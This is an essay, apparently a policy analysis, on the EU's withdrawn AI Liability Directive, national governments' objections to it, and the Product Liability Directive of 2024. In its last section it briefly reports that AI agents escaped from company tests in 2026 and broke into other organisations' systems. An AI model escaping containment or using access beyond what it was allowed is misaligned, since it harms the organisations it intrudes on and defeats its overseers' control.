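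Providers might also have mixed feelings about the idea. A readable model gives claimants evidence, but it could have helped the provider argue under Article 4(4) that claimants no longer needed the presumption of causality.

Making models easier to interpret may also make them less accurate, a well-known trade-off that Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe. This may matter little for loans, since banks used points-based scorecards long before machine learning. A drone that has to recognise a running child cannot work from a scorecard, but its designers could at least make it record which obstacles it detected.

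## Legal uncertainty, the directive's withdrawal and the law that remains

Ziosi and colleagues also argue that the directive would have reduced legal fragmentation (the differences between national laws) but not legal uncertainty. Even a victim with good evidence would have struggled to predict how a court would treat her claim.

### Differences between national laws

The Commission argued that without the directive injured people would face 27 different liability regimes, and that national courts might adapt existing rules case by case to reach a fair result. Ziosi and colleagues reply that the directive would have harmonised only the procedure for proving a claim, leaving fault and causality to national law. It also provided only for minimum harmonisation, meaning that countries could have treated claimants more generously than it required, for example by reversing the burden of proof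 completely.

The differences can be large. In Belgium, breaking any legal rule is in principle a fault, even if the rule protects someone other than the claimant. The Belgian government explained this in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a collection of comments from 14 governments. In Germany, a claim based on a broken rule succeeds only if the rule protects people like the claimant. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejected one applicant in Antwerp and another in Cologne, the same breach might count as fault only in Antwerp.

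Ziosi and colleagues also warn that technology companies would have an incentive to operate where liability is weakest. EU rules on cross-border disputes limit that incentive, because the law of the country where the damage occurs normally applies. A company could not escape Dutch law by moving its office to another member state, though it might avoid offering a risky product in the Netherlands. The practical differences between national liability rules may also be smaller than the researchers suggest. Peter Craddock, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that national regimes do not usually lead to very different outcomes.

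Full harmonisation would have removed more of the uncertainty, but countries with generous rules might have had to lower their protection. The Dutch government insisted on minimum harmonisation to avoid this. Ziosi and colleagues do not say which form of harmonisation they would have preferred.

### A scope that depended on the AI Act

The second source of uncertainty was the AI Act, which lawmakers were still negotiating when the paper appeared. Any change to the Act's list of high-risk systems would have changed who could ask for records. During the negotiations, for example, lawmakers agreed to add AI systems that manage water or energy supplies if those systems posed a severe environmental risk. The definition of AI was also unsettled.

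Ziosi and colleagues suggest that a borrower might not know whether a biased loan decision falls under the definition of AI or under ordinary consumer law. This example is weak because the borrower's lawyer could rely on both, and equality law applies whether or not the bank used AI.

The final AI Act provides better examples. The European Commission (2024) listed duties that lawmakers had added to the Act since 2022. For instance, companies have to train their staff to understand AI, and banks that use credit scoring have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. The Commission left open whether a breach of these duties should help a claimant to establish the presumption of causality.

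The Dutch government found a more serious problem: the proposal did not make clear whether a court had to accept a provider's own decision that its system was not high-risk. The final Act allows that decision in certain cases, even for a system with one of the listed uses, but the provider has to document and register it. If courts had to accept the decision, a company could have exempted its own records from the directive's disclosure rules.

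Delays to the AI Act would also have hindered claimants. The duties for the listed high-risk uses have been postponed to December 2027, and a claimant could not have shown that a provider had breached them before then.

### Guidance or a single law

Two of the paper's recommendations address these problems. In R1, Ziosi and colleagues ask for measures to make the AI Liability Directive and the Product Liability Directive work together. They consider a full merger unlikely, so they want guidance for claimants, defendants and courts. This guidance could identify where strict liability suits AI and where preventing harm costs less if the law focuses on providers' level of care. Lawmakers could then revise the two laws accordingly after a later evaluation. In R4, they ask lawmakers to treat the two directives and the AI Act as one framework and to clarify the Act's vague terms.

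Commission staff did part of this work in July 2024, when they analysed the links between the three laws (European Commission, 2024). They gave the example of a street-cleaning robot that hits a pushchair and hurts the child. The parents could sue the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, or the cleaning company for fault with the help of the AI Liability Directive. If the robot damaged a small firm's car instead, the firm could use only the second route, because the Product Liability Directive covers claims by individuals. This guidance is useful, but the Commission wrote it for governments and did not discuss when strict liability would be the better policy.

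Philipp Hacker, whose critique the paper cites for both sources of uncertainty, proposed to go further and replace the two directives with a single regulation that would fully harmonise the rules. A regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas each country has to write a directive into its own law.

Hacker also wrote a study that the European Parliament's research service published in September 2024, so its similar conclusions are not independent support for his critique. He recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI and discussed a mix of fault-based and strict liability, as Agence Europe reported in *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. He also proposed turning the directive into a regulation on liability for software in general, which Inside Privacy covered in *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive*. The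 regulation would have included software that falls outside the AI Act's definition of AI but can cause similar harm and be just as hard to examine, which would have avoided some arguments about what counts as AI.

R1 and R4 would have been easier to adopt than Hacker's regulation, but they would have left the 27 definitions of fault in place. His regulation would have dealt with the uncertainty more directly, but several governments already thought the directive interfered too much with national law. Finland strongly opposed disclosure before a lawsuit, and Lithuania thought the disclosure rules went further than necessary. Denmark objected to the study's idea to cover all software, because suppliers of low-risk systems might feel pressure to pay for safeguards designed for high-risk ones. Belgium preferred to put special rules for AI into the Product Liability Directive.

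### How the proposal failed

Lawmakers had suspended work on the proposal until they finished the AI Act. According to France, most governments had major reservations about continuing when a Council working group discussed it on 17 May 2024. In July, the European Commission (2024) sent them an updated text that took account of the final AI Act. Austria saw only minimal changes, but Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Updated AI liability proposal sent to EU legislators, with some significant changes* that new wording might significantly expand the liability of those who put risky AI into operation.

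Some member states remained sceptical after the update. In comments the Council circulated in October, France asked that negotiations not resume. It said that French courts could already order disclosure and presume causation, and that the proposal's many exceptions risked creating legal uncertainty. Sweden also thought the presumptions too complex. The Netherlands feared that defendants would prolong lawsuits by arguing about whether the presumption applied, and that Dutch claimants would face a heavier burden of proof than before. The fear of a heavier burden seems exaggerated if countries could have kept rules more favourable to claimants.

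Some governments were more positive. Croatia accepted the presumption of causality, and the Netherlands suggested workshops on concrete cases to simplify the text. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing.

On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". It promised to assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. The European Parliament had not yet taken a position. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who led its work on the directive, planned to publish a draft report in June, and the full Parliament was due to vote in February 2026.

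Parliament was also divided. In May 2025 its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the lead committee, legal affairs, to propose rejecting it. The European Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October. In December the legal affairs committee rejected a plan to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. The challenge would probably have failed. According to Verfassungsblog, the EU Court of Justice was likely to uphold a withdrawal for which the Commission gave adequate reasons.

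### Why the Commission withdrew it

The governments' reluctance is the best-documented explanation for the withdrawal. Most of them had major reservations nine months before the announcement, and their written comments show that they disagreed about whether to repair the text or abandon it. But reluctance alone does not explain why the Commission stopped when it did, since the Council presidency was willing to continue and Parliament had not yet voted.

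The Commission's drive to simplify EU law helps explain the timing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of that drive. In its work programme, the Commission promised to reduce the administrative burden, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the AI summit in Paris that same week that "we have to cut red tape".

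Voss blamed lobbying by large technology companies, which he said were terrified of liability. Kroet (2024) had reported for Euronews that the Brussels tech lobby and consumer groups disagreed about the need for the proposal, and the industry association CCIA Europe welcomed its withdrawal. The companies got what they wanted, but this does not show that they caused the decision. Voss himself had been less categorical while the proposal was pending, saying that he would consider dropping it if it added no value for businesses, consumers or member states (quoted in Stieffatre, *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*).

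Some observers also linked the withdrawal to the United States, because Vice President JD Vance had attacked European technology regulation at the Paris summit. Verfassungsblog acknowledges that American opposition may have influenced the Commission but notes that the proposal was already in trouble. The governments' reservations of May 2024 support that view.

There is no sign that Ziosi and colleagues' objections influenced the withdrawal. The Commission's stated reason was political, and Belgium cited Hacker's critique rather than theirs. Several governments shared their concern about legal certainty, but for a different reason. Ziosi and colleagues thought the directive left too much to national law, whereas France and Sweden thought its rules were too complicated and doubted that their own courts needed them.

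### The Product Liability Directive of 2024

The main EU law on compensation for harm from AI is now the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability*. It applies to products that reach the market after that date. The directive treats software as a product, so the developer of a defective AI system can be liable as its manufacturer. The maker of a general-purpose model that another company builds into its own product can also be liable.

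The new Product Liability Directive's rules on evidence are better for claimants in several ways than those the Commission withdrew. Under Article 9, a claimant who has made a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant, whether or not the AI system is high-risk. A court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate. The European Data Protection Supervisor had wanted a similar rule in the AI Liability Directive. However, Article 9 leaves access to evidence before a lawsuit to national law, and it also lets defendants request evidence from claimants.

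Article 10 makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove. A court has to presume the defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that protects against the kind of damage the claimant suffered.
- An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

The court must also presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If the case is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it, and the defendant can try to rebut the presumption.

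The Dutch government's example of a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair shows how the two directives differ. Under the AI Liability Directive, the parents would have had to prove that the AI had failed to recognise the chair, and they might not have been able to rule out a fault in the steering. Under the Product Liability Directive, they can sue the manufacturer over the whole machine, so it matters much less which part failed.

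The law also addresses the paper's criticism of minimum harmonisation, because countries generally cannot set stricter or more lenient rules on the matters it covers. But it covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not give rise to a claim under it. Manufacturers can also avoid liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

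The Commission's analysis of July 2024 gives the example of an insurer whose AI system discriminates against a customer because of incorrect training data and charges her more for life insurance. She has lost only money, so she cannot use the Product Liability Directive, but the AI Liability Directive would have helped her with a claim against the provider. The same limit excludes a loan applicant whom a bank rejects and a woman who never sees a job advert. EU law therefore gives people injured by a machine better access to evidence than it gives the victims of discrimination who most concern Ziosi and colleagues.

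Those victims can still use equality law, with its shared burden of proof, or national rules on fault. The Czech government had asked how the directive's presumption would fit with equality law's own rules on proof.

Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a July 2025 study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, found both directives insufficient, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. Bertolini (2025) instead recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible for each. Claimants would then know whom to sue, but such a law would help victims of discrimination only if it also covered financial loss or the discrimination itself.

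### Calls to revive the directive

The subject came up again in autumn 2026, after AI agents had escaped from company tests and broken into other organisations' systems. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. Several members of the European Parliament disagreed, and some asked the Commission in a written question to revive the directive.

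The dispute reached the full Parliament on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that its manufacturer has to pay for the damage. She wanted AI companies to face the same standard, including while they develop and test their systems. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules and accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a different planet.

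Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the Commission's decision to withdraw the directive, citing "a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that nobody expected an agreement soon and that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had already answered Kokalari's argument in an interview with Tech Policy Press. He said that fines under the Act can punish a company but do not compensate its victims. The Act also lets people complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of some decisions, but neither gives them compensation.

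Van Sparrentak's comparison is less convincing, because the Product Liability Directive will already apply to an AI product that burns its owner or the owner's furniture. The attacks by AI agents are a better example of what the law doesn't cover. One victim, Hugging Face, is a company that hosts AI models, and the Product Liability Directive covers only individuals. A model still in testing also may not count as a product on the market. The AI Liability Directive would have let companies sue for fault, but its disclosure rules would have helped Hugging Face only if the agents had counted as a high-risk system. Reviving the 2022 text unchanged might therefore disappoint some of the people asking for it.

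The case for new rules also has some support outside the left. In the October debate, Voss called for an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements. On 10 November, the liberal group in Parliament held a seminar on children and chatbots, with speakers including Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after using Character.AI. Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) cites the Commission's promise to assess whether a new proposal is warranted, and argues that the assessment should consider how easily families can obtain redress.
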